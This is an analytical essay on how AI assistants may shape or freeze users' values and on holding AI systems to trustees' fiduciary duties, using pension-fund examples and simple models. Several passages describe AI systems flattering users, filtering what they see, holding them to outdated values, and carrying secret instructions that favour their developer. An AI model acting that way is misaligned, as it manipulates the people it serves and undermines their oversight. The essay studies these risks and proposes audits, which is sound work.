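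That limit is incomplete. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's average expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as a human tutor when the system is an AI tutor. Suppose a system had an even chance of turning a neutral member into a passionate supporter of oil or an equally passionate opponent. Her average expected preference would still be neutral, so the formula would give an influence of zero. A better measure would compare the whole range of outcomes.

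A developer who adopted Kanwal and Tran's framework would still have to decide how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these are partly moral choices.

### A population that lags behind

Assistants could also do harm by keeping people as they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, present a mathematical model from Google DeepMind in which assistants slow their users' adaptation to a changing society. For one user with one assistant, it consists of two equations:

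d*V*/d*t* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

- *V* is the user's values, which the researchers treat as a position in an abstract space.
- *M* is the assistant's record of those values.
- *E* is the set of values that best suits current social conditions.
- *t* is time, which the researchers measure in steps, so d*V*/d*t* and d*M*/d*t* are the speeds at which *V* and *M* change.
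- *α* (alpha) is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record.
- *w* is how quickly the user learns from social conditions.
- *λ* (lambda) is how quickly the assistant updates its record.

The researchers call *α* "alignment strength", but they admit this use of the term may not be standard. *α* measures how much the assistant influences the user, and has little to do with how well the assistant carries out tasks.

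Suppose *E* moves at a steady speed *v*. After a while the user and the record move at the same speed, each some distance behind. The record moves at speed *v* only if the user is *v*/*λ* ahead of it, so the assistant holds the user back by *αv*/*λ*. The user's own learning, *w*(*E* − *V*), must make up for this and also supply the speed *v*. The user's lag is therefore

*E* − *V* = *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

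The table uses *w* = 0.05. Its last column comes from the same equations and assumes that the user and the assistant had both fully adapted before *E* jumped to a new position and stayed there.

| Pull (*α*) | Speed of updating (*λ*) | Lag behind steady change, as a multiple of *v* | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
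| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 16 |

A lag of 40 times the drift speed means the user's values suit the conditions of 40 steps ago. The steps do not correspond to any real length of time, but if each were a month, a user with no assistant would be 20 months behind and a user whose assistant pulls strongly would be ten years behind. Faster updating removes most of the extra delay, because the assistant then pulls the user towards a more recent record.

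Users may not notice that an assistant is holding them back. The gap between a user and the assistant's record is *v*/*λ* for any *α*. Someone who judges an assistant by how well it reflects their values will therefore see no difference between one that barely influences them and one that keeps them years behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and point out that a flattering assistant makes it harder to escape.

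They also simulated 1,000 users who each had an assistant and influenced one another. In one experiment, they suddenly moved *E* by 0.8 units and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Average utility measures how well people's values and their assistants' records fit social conditions. Recovery took significantly longer when *α* was higher. The delay grew sharply when the pull was strong and the record was out of date (*α* above 0.25 and *λ* below 0.1).

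A smaller experiment lasted 150 steps, with a 1.5-unit shock at step 30. The population with *α* = 0.1 recovered quickly, but the one with *α* = 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

Tomašev and colleagues' own analysis suggests that this second population, which they describe as trapped, was only slow to adjust. They prove that the effects of a shock eventually fade whenever every parameter is above zero. With the values in the table, a single user with *α* = 0.5 would adjust to about 63% of a sudden change in 120 steps, compared with 94% for a user with *α* = 0.1.

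Lasting lock-in requires an additional condition, such as the assistant also controlling what people learn about the world. In one extension of the model, a share of what the user sees reflects the assistant's record instead of actual conditions. Filtering half of the user's information this way raises the lag from 40 to 90, and filtering 90% raises it to 490. If the assistant filters everything, the user never catches up.

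Delay can also spread from individuals to institutions. In another extension, *E* partly follows people's values, as it would if voters' opinions shaped the law. If institutions respond to the public as quickly as people learn and *α* is zero, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The fraction falls to a third when *α* is 0.1 and to a seventh when it is 0.5.

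### What the equations leave out

The model assumes that a best set of values, *E*, exists independently of what people think, and that people do well to move towards it. This is reasonable for some changes. If a city floods more often, its residents need to care more about flood defences. But an American in the 1920s who came to support compulsory sterilisation as social conditions changed would also have thought they were adapting successfully. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that a pull towards the past might protect people when others are eroding their rights.

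The other main assumption is that the assistant's influence always pulls users towards their past and never gives them new evidence or helps them reconsider. The researchers prove that, under steady change, any increase in *α* makes people worse off, but this follows almost directly from assuming that *α* has no other effect. The experiments they cite show that AI systems can change people's opinions, but not that assistants pull people back towards their own earlier views.

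These simulations use a fixed population, so new generations never replace the users. Tomašev and colleagues say their results are a reasonable approximation only within one generation. This is a serious gap for a pension fund, since half of the invented fund's members in 2045 joined after 2025. If each newcomer's assistant started with no record, replacement would reduce the average lag. But if the fund saved money by giving newcomers a starting record based on existing members, its assistants would pull younger members towards older members' values.

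Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment. When a user's values were far from *E*, the assistant's pull would weaken and its record would update faster. In their simulation of a sudden change, this frees a user who would have been held to obsolete values by a constant *α* of 0.8. But the assistant would have to know how far the user was from *E*, and therefore which values were right. The researchers accept that a real system would need an indirect signal instead, and that rapid updating could make it unstable.

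### Values that can no longer be revised

The fear of value lock-in does not depend on this model. The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but they died, and their successors held different values. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because software can be copied exactly and run indefinitely. A group that controlled such systems might enforce its values for far longer than any dynasty has. Most societies accepted slavery for much of history, so a generation confident in its values may still be badly wrong. Lock-in would prevent its successors from correcting the mistake.

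*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes how values could become fixed without anyone intending it. Language models learn opinions from what people write and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps to train the next models. Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of people's conversations with GPT models fell suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but people may also have started using the models for different tasks, and the diversity of their conversations is only an indirect sign of what they value.

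A developer's own principles could also make people more alike. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose circumstances call for opposite values, +1 and −1, and a developer who builds fixed values of zero into every assistant. Suppose *α* is 0.1, *w* is 0.05, and the assistants' records move towards the developer's values as quickly as towards their users'. The groups then settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as their circumstances call for, even if they never speak to each other.

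### Preferences that are too easy to change

Static alignment keeps a system to the preferences people had when they gave the instruction. A system that follows their latest preferences instead may respond to meaningless changes. If someone's answers vary at random around a settled view, as some moral judgements do, the record kept by an assistant with *λ* = 0.1 varies 23% as much as the answers, and with *λ* = 0.5 it varies 58% as much. Faster updating cuts the lag in the earlier table from 40 to 24, but it makes the record two and a half times as variable.

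Organised groups can also capture a system that reacts quickly. Suppose the invented fund runs a monthly poll and 67 of its 1,000 members reply, the same response rate as in the Dutch vote. If 28 of them want to sell the oil shares, support is 42%. Campaigners then get another 20 supporters to reply, and support rises to 55% although nobody has changed their mind. A system that follows the latest majority would sell. A system that weights the new poll at 0.1 and its previous estimate at 0.9 would put support at only 43%.

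Even without campaigners, a system may drift by following preferences it helped create. If the fund's assistant raised support for selling by one percentage point a year, it would produce the same rise by 2045 as cohort replacement did. Trustees who saw only the totals could not tell whether the rise came from a new generation or from the assistant.

AI systems are already persuasive enough for this to be a realistic concern. Tomašev and colleagues cite a debating experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about its opponents. In another study they cite, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that result, which is the reverse of Bob's story,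 but a ban on all influence would prevent it.

For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as buying a 30-year stake in a pipeline, adapting too quickly is usually riskier than adapting slowly. But a slow system is safe only if someone can still change its instructions when its members' values really have changed.

Trustees can also measure an assistant's influence directly, for example by giving 200 randomly chosen members ordinary written information instead of the assistant. If 62% of the members with the assistant wanted to sell and 48% of the others did, the gap would be too large to be explained by chance. The true effect might be larger, because members talk to one another. Trustees could then check whether what the assistant had told members was true, since the comparison would not show whether its influence was good.

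### What AI companies tell their models

Leading AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and some of these cover influence over users. In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic told them not to manipulate people, and accepted users' reliance on a model where they would endorse it on reflection. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own.

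These instructions would rule out the worst treatment of Bob, but they don't settle what to do about Alice, who may have changed her mind without any manipulation. Asking what she would endorse on reflection doesn't help unless someone decides which Alice should reflect, the one who asked for healthy food or the one who wants a burger.

Tomašev and colleagues point to another part of Anthropic's constitution, which compares rules with judgement. Rules are predictable but can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw, whereas judgement can adapt. They think a model that relies more on judgement should, in principle, cope better as society changes. But judgement makes it harder for a pension fund to know how a system will interpret its mandate in twenty years.

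Anthropic has said it expects to keep revising its constitution, which makes permanent lock-in less likely. But the company decides when to revise it and what to change. If a fund's assistant runs on the company's latest model, a revision in 2031 could alter how the assistant weighs the interests of young and old members, even though neither the members nor the fund's sponsors asked for a change.

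## Could an AI system be held to a trustee's duties?

A pension fund could try to hold an AI assistant to the standards that already bind trustees, rather than let its software supplier decide how the assistant weighs young members against old ones. Trust law has dealt for centuries with powerful agents who act for people unable to supervise them, including people not yet born. But a court can question a trustee, order them to pay and appoint someone else, and it cannot do any of these things to software.

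### What large funds use AI for

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the world's largest, at $2.1 trillion. In 2025 its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, started using large language models to screen every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. The models search public sources for signs of forced labour, corruption or fraud, and staff see any warnings within 24 hours of the investment. The managers say they always review this information before deciding what to do, and that they have sold several holdings before other investors noticed the problem.

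About half of the fund's 700 employees write their own tools with Anthropic's Claude models, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). Stian Kirkeberg, the head of machine learning and AI, expects to eventually let AI agents make some limited decisions while staff monitor them, but the fund does not do this yet because the tools still make errors. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*, its plan for 2026 to 2028, promises that technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it". The plan also reports that the fund already automates 98% of its 49 million yearly transactions, so the promise applies more to decisions about what to own and how to act as an owner than to carrying out trades. European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy* reports that the managers also aim to halve manual processes and create "digital colleagues" for routine tasks.

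In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, cut its ties with ISS and Glass Lewis, according to Fortune (2026). These are the leading proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investors should vote at company meetings. JPMorgan replaced them with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the change would be complete by the end of March. According to an internal memo described by Private Banker International, the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers.

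Legal responsibility still rests with people and firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American investment advisers. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the director of its investment management division, speaking personally, imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of company documents and drafts voting recommendations almost for free, but said somebody must review the output. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, published in December 2026, an adviser who accepts the power to vote owes the client care and loyalty, and must investigate enough to avoid voting on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. SEC chair Paul Atkins said advisers remain responsible for votes even when they use a proxy adviser, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says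 Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Replacing the proxy adviser with software would probably not change that.

Norway's fund has a longer chain of responsibility. It belongs to the Norwegian people, the finance ministry is formally responsible for it, and the central bank makes the investment decisions on behalf of current and future generations.

The value of human review depends on how people do it. The Norwegian fund voted on 108,325 proposals in 2025. Spending five minutes on each would take about 9,000 hours, or a year's work for five full-time employees, which a fund of that size can afford. A small fund that owns the same shares probably can't. The SEC director observed that overriding a default takes effort in any setting, and a reviewer who has agreed with the software a thousand times in a row may have stopped reading. The Norwegian fund publishes its votes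 five days before each meeting, which at least gives outsiders a chance to point out mistakes.

### Designing software for a fiduciary

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure for organisations that already owe fiduciary duties and want to automate part of their work. The duties stay with the organisation. Its designers must settle six matters, in this order:

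1. **Context:** what activity the system is for, and which rules govern it.
2. **Identification:** who the principals are, and whether some take priority.
3. **Assessment:** how to find out what is in their interests, and how far to discount later benefits.
4. **Aggregation:** how to combine different principals' interests, and whose prevail in a conflict.
5. **Loyalty:** whether the system's objective matches those interests.
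6. **Care:** how much skill and caution the activity requires.

A designer who begins by asking whether a system is loyal has already assumed whom it serves. For a pension fund, the trust's rules and pension law settle much of the first two questions. Aggregation, or how to combine people's interests, is harder to settle. Benthall and Shekman accept that any method involves a moral choice. The duty of impartiality narrows that choice only a little, by ruling out self-interest and favouritism.

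They also distinguish two readings of loyalty. A system could obey its principals' instructions, or it could use judgement to serve their best interests. They prefer the second because instructions to a complicated system are never complete. It also fits pension law. But it gives software more room to be wrong about what members need, and the risk grows the longer a mandate runs without review.

Benthall and Shekman warn that their procedure can never guarantee compliance, because courts judge fiduciaries after they have acted. They imagine a social network that trains its software to maximise engagement and says in court that it took engagement as a sign of what users wanted. A judge who had read the research on addiction might call that negligent. A pension fund that trained its assistant on members' satisfaction would run a similar risk.

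*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) places duties on the developer, or on whoever else controls the system. Trustees are fiduciaries because of their position, but a person can also become a fiduciary through the way a relationship develops. Lange argues that this happens when a developer builds an assistant that appears to act for its users and invites them to rely on it for months, while the developer keeps the power to alter its behaviour and memory. The developer would then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and could breach these duties even if nobody was harmed. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) makes a similar case by comparing conversational agents with lawyers, surgeons and investment managers.

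Lange's proposal would help a fund if the developer of its AI model rewrote the model's principles, because the developer would have to disclose important changes. It would help less with disputes between generations, because Lange considers one user and one developer at a time. Conflicts between users, which the duty of impartiality is meant to address, are left for later work.

### A role instead of a set of preferences

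*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* still relies on an estimate of people's interests, which designers may have to infer from what people do or say they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* instead recommends aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate. Different systems would follow different standards, and no single system would have to represent humanity. The paper's reason is that a person's preferences can change, and can conflict from one setting to another, so they do not tell a designer what to aim at. Adding up many people's preferences may also produce a total that does not reflect what is good for them, and people can distort that total by misreporting what they want.

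A trustee's duties are attractive for a fund that will outlast its members because a standard such as "deal fairly with retirees and workers" does not need rewriting whenever opinion on oil shifts. The standard also gives an AI system grounds to disregard a sudden majority that campaigners have organised in a monthly poll.

But standards for roles change too. Benthall and Shekman note that the American rule for trustees once favored regular income over speculative gains, and now follows modern portfolio theory, which judges the risk and return of a portfolio as a whole. A machine that had applied the older rule for a century would have provided well for many widows but poorly for many grandchildren. The people who negotiate a standard in 2026 also cannot include those who will join in 2046. A role-based system therefore still needs someone with the authority to revise the role, and a date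 on which they must consider revising it.

### How much of each duty can software carry out?

Engineers can test whether software meets parts of a trustee's duty of loyalty. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf. In this benchmark, an agent breaches loyalty if it commits the person to terms worse than the limit they set. To succeed, it must reach an agreement within its mandate if one is possible, walk away if none is, and never exceed its authority or reveal confidential facts.

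Divided loyalties are harder to detect than bad terms. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a company that deploys an agent can give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's. Suppose a fund's voting software runs on a model made by a company whose directors are up for election. Auditors could submit the same ballot under another company's name and see whether the recommendation changed. They could repeat the test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human trustee. But a court can make a disloyal trustee hand over any profit, whereas the profit from software that favors its developer would go to the developer. The court could recover that profit only if a contract, a regulation or a duty like the one Lange proposes bound the developer.

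To support the duty of impartiality, a system could show how every large decision affects each age group, then pause until a trustee records why the result is fair. Auditors could also test for bias by changing members' details, but changing only their ages wouldn't be enough, because a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old should often be treated differently. Someone has to decide which differences are legitimate. The law leaves trustees to decide how much weight each group's interests get, so a board that never discussed those weights because they were set inside the software would struggle to show that it had considered anyone's interests fairly.

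Under the **proper purpose** rule, trustees must use each power only for the purpose it was given for. The Norwegian fund lends shares to earn income and cannot vote them while they are on loan. A manager who lent out every share to avoid taking sides in an awkward vote would arguably be misusing the power to lend. The fund's rules prevent this by requiring it to keep some shares in every company off loan. Designers can write such a rule into an AI system and withhold powers the system does not need, but they can't list every misuse in advance. If the parties disagree about what a power is for, a court has to decide.

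English trustees do not generally have to tell beneficiaries why they exercised a discretion as they did, but good records make a decision much easier to defend. An AI system can store every document it consulted and every version of its instructions, which is far more than most minutes contain. The system's own explanation is less reliable, because a language model can give a plausible account that does not match how it reached its answer. Rerunning the decision with one fact changed is a better test. If the stated reason for rejecting a toll road was that the operator had too much debt, the system should rate the same road more favourably when the operator has less debt. In a dispute, a barrister could then ask the trustees why they thought these checks were enough.

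The trustees in both *Cowan* and *Butler-Sloss* asked a court for directions before acting. Software can imitate this by stopping when a decision is irreversible or when its instructions conflict. But it is not a legal person and cannot bring a case, so a trustee would have to take its question to court. The designers must also decide how often it should stop. If a system referred one in every thousand of the Norwegian fund's votes to a person, staff would receive 108 questions a year, which they could answer carefully. If it referred one in ten, they would receive nearly 11,000. Human trustees have a personal reason to ask, since following a judge's directions normally protects them from later claims. Software has no such reason, so its designers have to build in the equivalent caution.

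An AI system should be easier to remove than a human trustee, provided it can be switched off without its cooperation. Replacing it is harder. A fund that has let its experienced staff go may have nobody to take over, and a new system from the same developer may interpret the mandate in the same way. A fund can keep removal realistic by storing its records in a format other suppliers can use and by having staff run the fund without the system for a week each year. Even then, somebody must have the legal power to order the change and be willing to use it.

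### One tunnel, several ways of counting

Whoever decides how much weight each group's preferences get can determine the outcome. For example, a hypothetical fund with £1 billion could buy a stake in a toll tunnel that would pay a steady income but that it could never sell. Retirees like the income, while workers dislike having their money tied up.

| | Retirees | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| View of the tunnel | In favour | Against |
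| People | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Savings | £600 million | £400 million |
| Years each person has left in the fund | 15 | 45 |
| Person-years | 60,000 | 225,000 |

If each person gets one vote, the fund rejects the tunnel by 5,000 to 4,000. If it weights votes by savings, as companies weight shareholders' votes by shares, it approves the tunnel. If it weights votes by how many years each person will live with the decision, it rejects the tunnel by 225,000 to 60,000.

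All three methods ignore how much the tunnel matters to anyone. If it were worth £3,000 to each retiree and cost each worker £2,000, the retirees would gain £12 million and the workers would lose £10 million. A board that added up these gains and losses would buy. Trustees could still reasonably refuse, because they may care about who loses as well as the total.

The table also leaves out future members. Suppose 6,000 people will join over the next ten years and each will stay for 55 years, adding 330,000 person-years. Let *p* be the chance that they will favour the tunnel, and assume for simplicity that they will all agree. The expected person-years in favour are greater than those against if

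60,000 + 330,000*p* > 225,000 + 330,000(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 660,000*p* > 495,000, so *p* must be above 75%. For any fund, if *F* is the number of present members' person-years in favour, *A* the number against and *J* the number that joiners will add, then *p* must be above

1/2 + (*A* − *F*) / 2*J*

Forecasts of people's values are not good enough to support 75% confidence about members who have not yet joined. Even a forecast that met that threshold could be a poor basis for a permanent purchase. At 80% confidence, there would be a one-in-five chance of ending up with 555,000 person-years against the tunnel and 60,000 in favour.

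The threshold also depends on how the designers count person-years. If they gave joiners' years half weight because joiners are not yet members, *J* would fall to 165,000 and the threshold would rise to 100%, so the tunnel could at best tie. If the stake instead expired after thirty years and they counted only the years until then, workers would have 150,000 person-years, as would joiners arriving evenly over the first decade, and the threshold would be 80%.

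### Waiting, or buying with a way out

Besides buying the tunnel permanently or refusing it, the fund could wait ten years, by which time all the joiners will have arrived and the board can ask them. It could also buy now with a review clause that lets it return the stake after ten years for the price it paid.

To compare these options, give each year of ownership one point for every member who favours the tunnel and take away one for every member who opposes it. Not owning it scores zero. Over the first ten years, retirees contribute 40,000 points, workers −50,000, and joiners, who will have been members for five years on average, either 30,000 or −30,000. After that, ownership is worth a further 145,000 points if the joiners approve and −455,000 if they don't. A fund that can still choose in year ten will therefore own the tunnel only if they approve. The expected scores are:

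- buying permanently: 660,000*p* − 495,000
- waiting: 145,000*p*
- buying with a review clause: 205,000*p* − 40,000

| Chance that joiners will approve | Buy permanently | Wait ten years | Buy with a review clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −165,000 | 72,500 | 62,500 |
| 75% | 0 | 108,750 | 113,750 |
| 90% | 99,000 | 130,500 | 144,500 |

Waiting is best when *p* is below two-thirds, and buying with the review clause is best when *p* is above that. Buying permanently beats waiting only if *p* is above about 96%, and it never beats buying with the clause. The clause's advantage over buying permanently is the value of keeping an option open, measured here in members' approval instead of money.

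The calculation assumes that the review clause is free and that the tunnel will still be for sale at the same price in ten years. But sellers usually charge for a right to hand something back, and another investor may buy the stake. Waiting would also deprive the retirees of ten of their fifteen years of income from the tunnel, so a system that always waited would regularly favour the young. The review clause protects joiners only if the fund's assistant has not shaped their opinion of the tunnel in the meantime.

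Software can produce all these figures in seconds and show the board which assumption changes the answer. It should not apply one formula automatically, because trustees must actually exercise their discretion. A board that adopted person-years in 2026 and never reconsidered the choice would not be doing so.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A trustee knows whom the trust is for, even if some of the beneficiaries are unborn. A general-purpose assistant may have hundreds of millions of users, and many of their interests conflict. The same model might advise a pension fund on whether to accept a takeover bid while helping the bidder keep the price down. A law firm would normally refuse to act for both sides, but a developer that refused such conflicts would have to turn away much of its business.

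Benthall and Shekman's partial reply is that nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes. A lawyer, for example, owes loyalty only to clients, and only in their legal affairs. A system that works only for one pension fund can have a class of beneficiaries as definite as the trustees' own, and the developer can keep its records and instructions separate from those of other customers. This reply works for the fund's system, but it leaves most uses of a general assistant outside the analogy. It also doesn't address people who are affected by a fund's decisions but will never be members.

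The lack of an agreed purpose is a more serious problem. A trust deed specifies what the money is for, while "benefit humanity" gives a system almost no guidance on whether to build a promenade or keep a marsh. Even pension law's narrower purpose is open to dispute, and American officials have changed their reading of it after most changes of president. The best answer is that trust law requires someone with authority to set a purpose and someone else to be able to enforce it, but has never required complete agreement about ends. In November 2025 Norway's government suspended the central bank's power to exclude more companies from the fund on ethical grounds and appointed a committee to review the rules. Software that went on excluding companies would have breached its mandate, however good its ethics. The example supports giving a system a purpose that an accountable body can revise, but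 also shows that such a body can change a fund's ethics quickly.

The hardest objection to answer is about scale. Courts can safely give trustees wide discretion partly because there are many boards and they make different mistakes. Suppose 500 funds each have a 2% chance of misreading a similar clause in their mandates. If their mistakes are independent, about ten funds will get it wrong, and members of the other 490 will be unaffected. If all 500 use the same model, the expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 2% chance that every fund gets it wrong and a 98% chance that none does. The SEC director complained that a handful of proxy advisers had gained the power to impose their views on much of the American market. A handful of AI models could gain similar power over many more kinds of decision.

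If many funds use the same model, its developer can correct an error for all of them at once, and researchers can check a hundred thousand of its decisions for bias towards the old or the young. Regulators could also require large funds to use different models, or to have a second model check major decisions. These measures would work well for share votes, which happen every year, but would do little if 500 funds had already bought 30-year assets on the same mistaken reading, since correcting the software would not undo the purchases.
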